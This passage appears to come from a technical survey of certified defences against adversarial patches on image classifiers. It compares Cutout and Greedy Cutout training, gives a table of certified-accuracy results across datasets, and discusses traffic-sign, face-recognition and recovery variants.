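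To certify an image, the classifier must be correct under all 666 different pairs of masks, counting each single mask as a pair with itself. Two 9 by 9 masks can hide 16% of a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier that errs on 1% of masked images could lose very few certificates if its errors fell on the same few images, or nearly all of them if the errors were spread evenly.

### Cutout and worst-case masks

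Xiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their classifiers with Cutout, placing two 128 by 128 squares at random positions on each 224 by 224 image. They enlarged the small CIFAR images to this size. The squares are larger than the defence's masks, though part of a square may fall outside the image.

Random squares seldom land on the pair of positions that gives the highest loss. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with a search called Greedy Cutout. For each training image, the search tries every mask in the defence's set and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then tries each mask in combination with the first, again keeps the one with the highest loss, and trains the classifier on the image with both masks applied. This takes 71 forward passes per image, compared with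 666 for trying all pairs. The table shows a version that starts with larger masks and then narrows the search, which needs only 26.

The table gives certified accuracy with 36 masks, for patches covering 2% of each ImageNet image and 2.4% of each image in the other datasets. ResNet is a 50-layer residual network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | No Cutout, Xiang and colleagues | Cutout, Xiang and colleagues | Cutout, Saha and colleagues | Greedy Cutout, Saha and colleagues |
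|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ImageNet | 41.6% | 53.0% | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 78.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 61.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.9% | 65.3% | 55.5% | 67.5% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 59.4% | 62.1% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 89.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 54.2% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 74.5% |
| ViT, SVHN | 18.4% | 71.7% | 67.5% | 76.8% |

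Ordinary Cutout nearly always brings a larger gain than the switch from it to Greedy Cutout. Ordinary Cutout helps most on SVHN, where a mask can hide the whole digit, and least for the transformer on ImageNet, which already tolerated masks fairly well. In the second study, Greedy Cutout adds another 2 to 12 points. The 12-point gain, on SVHN, is doubtful because the two groups' results for ordinary Cutout on that dataset differ by 10 points. Against a 3% patch on ImageNet, Greedy Cutout raised the transformer's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%.

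The gain comes from choosing mask positions that are hard for the classifier, not from matching the shape of the defence's masks. Saha and colleagues found that masks drawn at random from the defence's own set worked no better than ordinary Cutout. Hiding the regions that a heat map marked as important helped only a little. Searching all 666 pairs of masks gave 85.1% for the ResNet on CIFAR-10, barely more than the greedy search.

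DeVries and Taylor found that targeted masks did not improve clean accuracy any further. Clean accuracy depends on the average image, where the hole usually does little harm. A certificate depends on the worst pair of masks, so searching for harmful masks helps here.

Traffic signs are a hard case because the defence's masks can cover the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. With normal training, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of the images for their small network and 4.8% for a 50-layer one. Training on pairs of these masks, with extra weight on the centre, raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. But their baseline left out the Cutout step that Xiang and colleagues use by default, so ordinary Cutout might have produced much of the same gain.

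In their test with real patches, adding the defence without mask training lowered the 50-layer network's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%, because the classifier misread the masked signs. With mask training, the defended network reached 85.7%.

*RADAP* (2023) locates a patch on a face and blanks it out, so the recogniser has to identify the face with that part missing. Its training uses Cutout with varied shapes, on the grounds that rectangles are too uniform to prepare a network for real patches.

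The guarantee covers patches up to the assumed size, but not small changes to every pixel, since masks leave most of those in place. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. The procedure is also slow, and with 36 masks the transformer took 672 milliseconds per image instead of 17.

PatchCleanser's certificate also applies only to clean images with known labels, so it can't be used to verify the prediction for an image that already has a patch on it. *MRCert* (2026) is a masking defence that provides certified recovery for such images.
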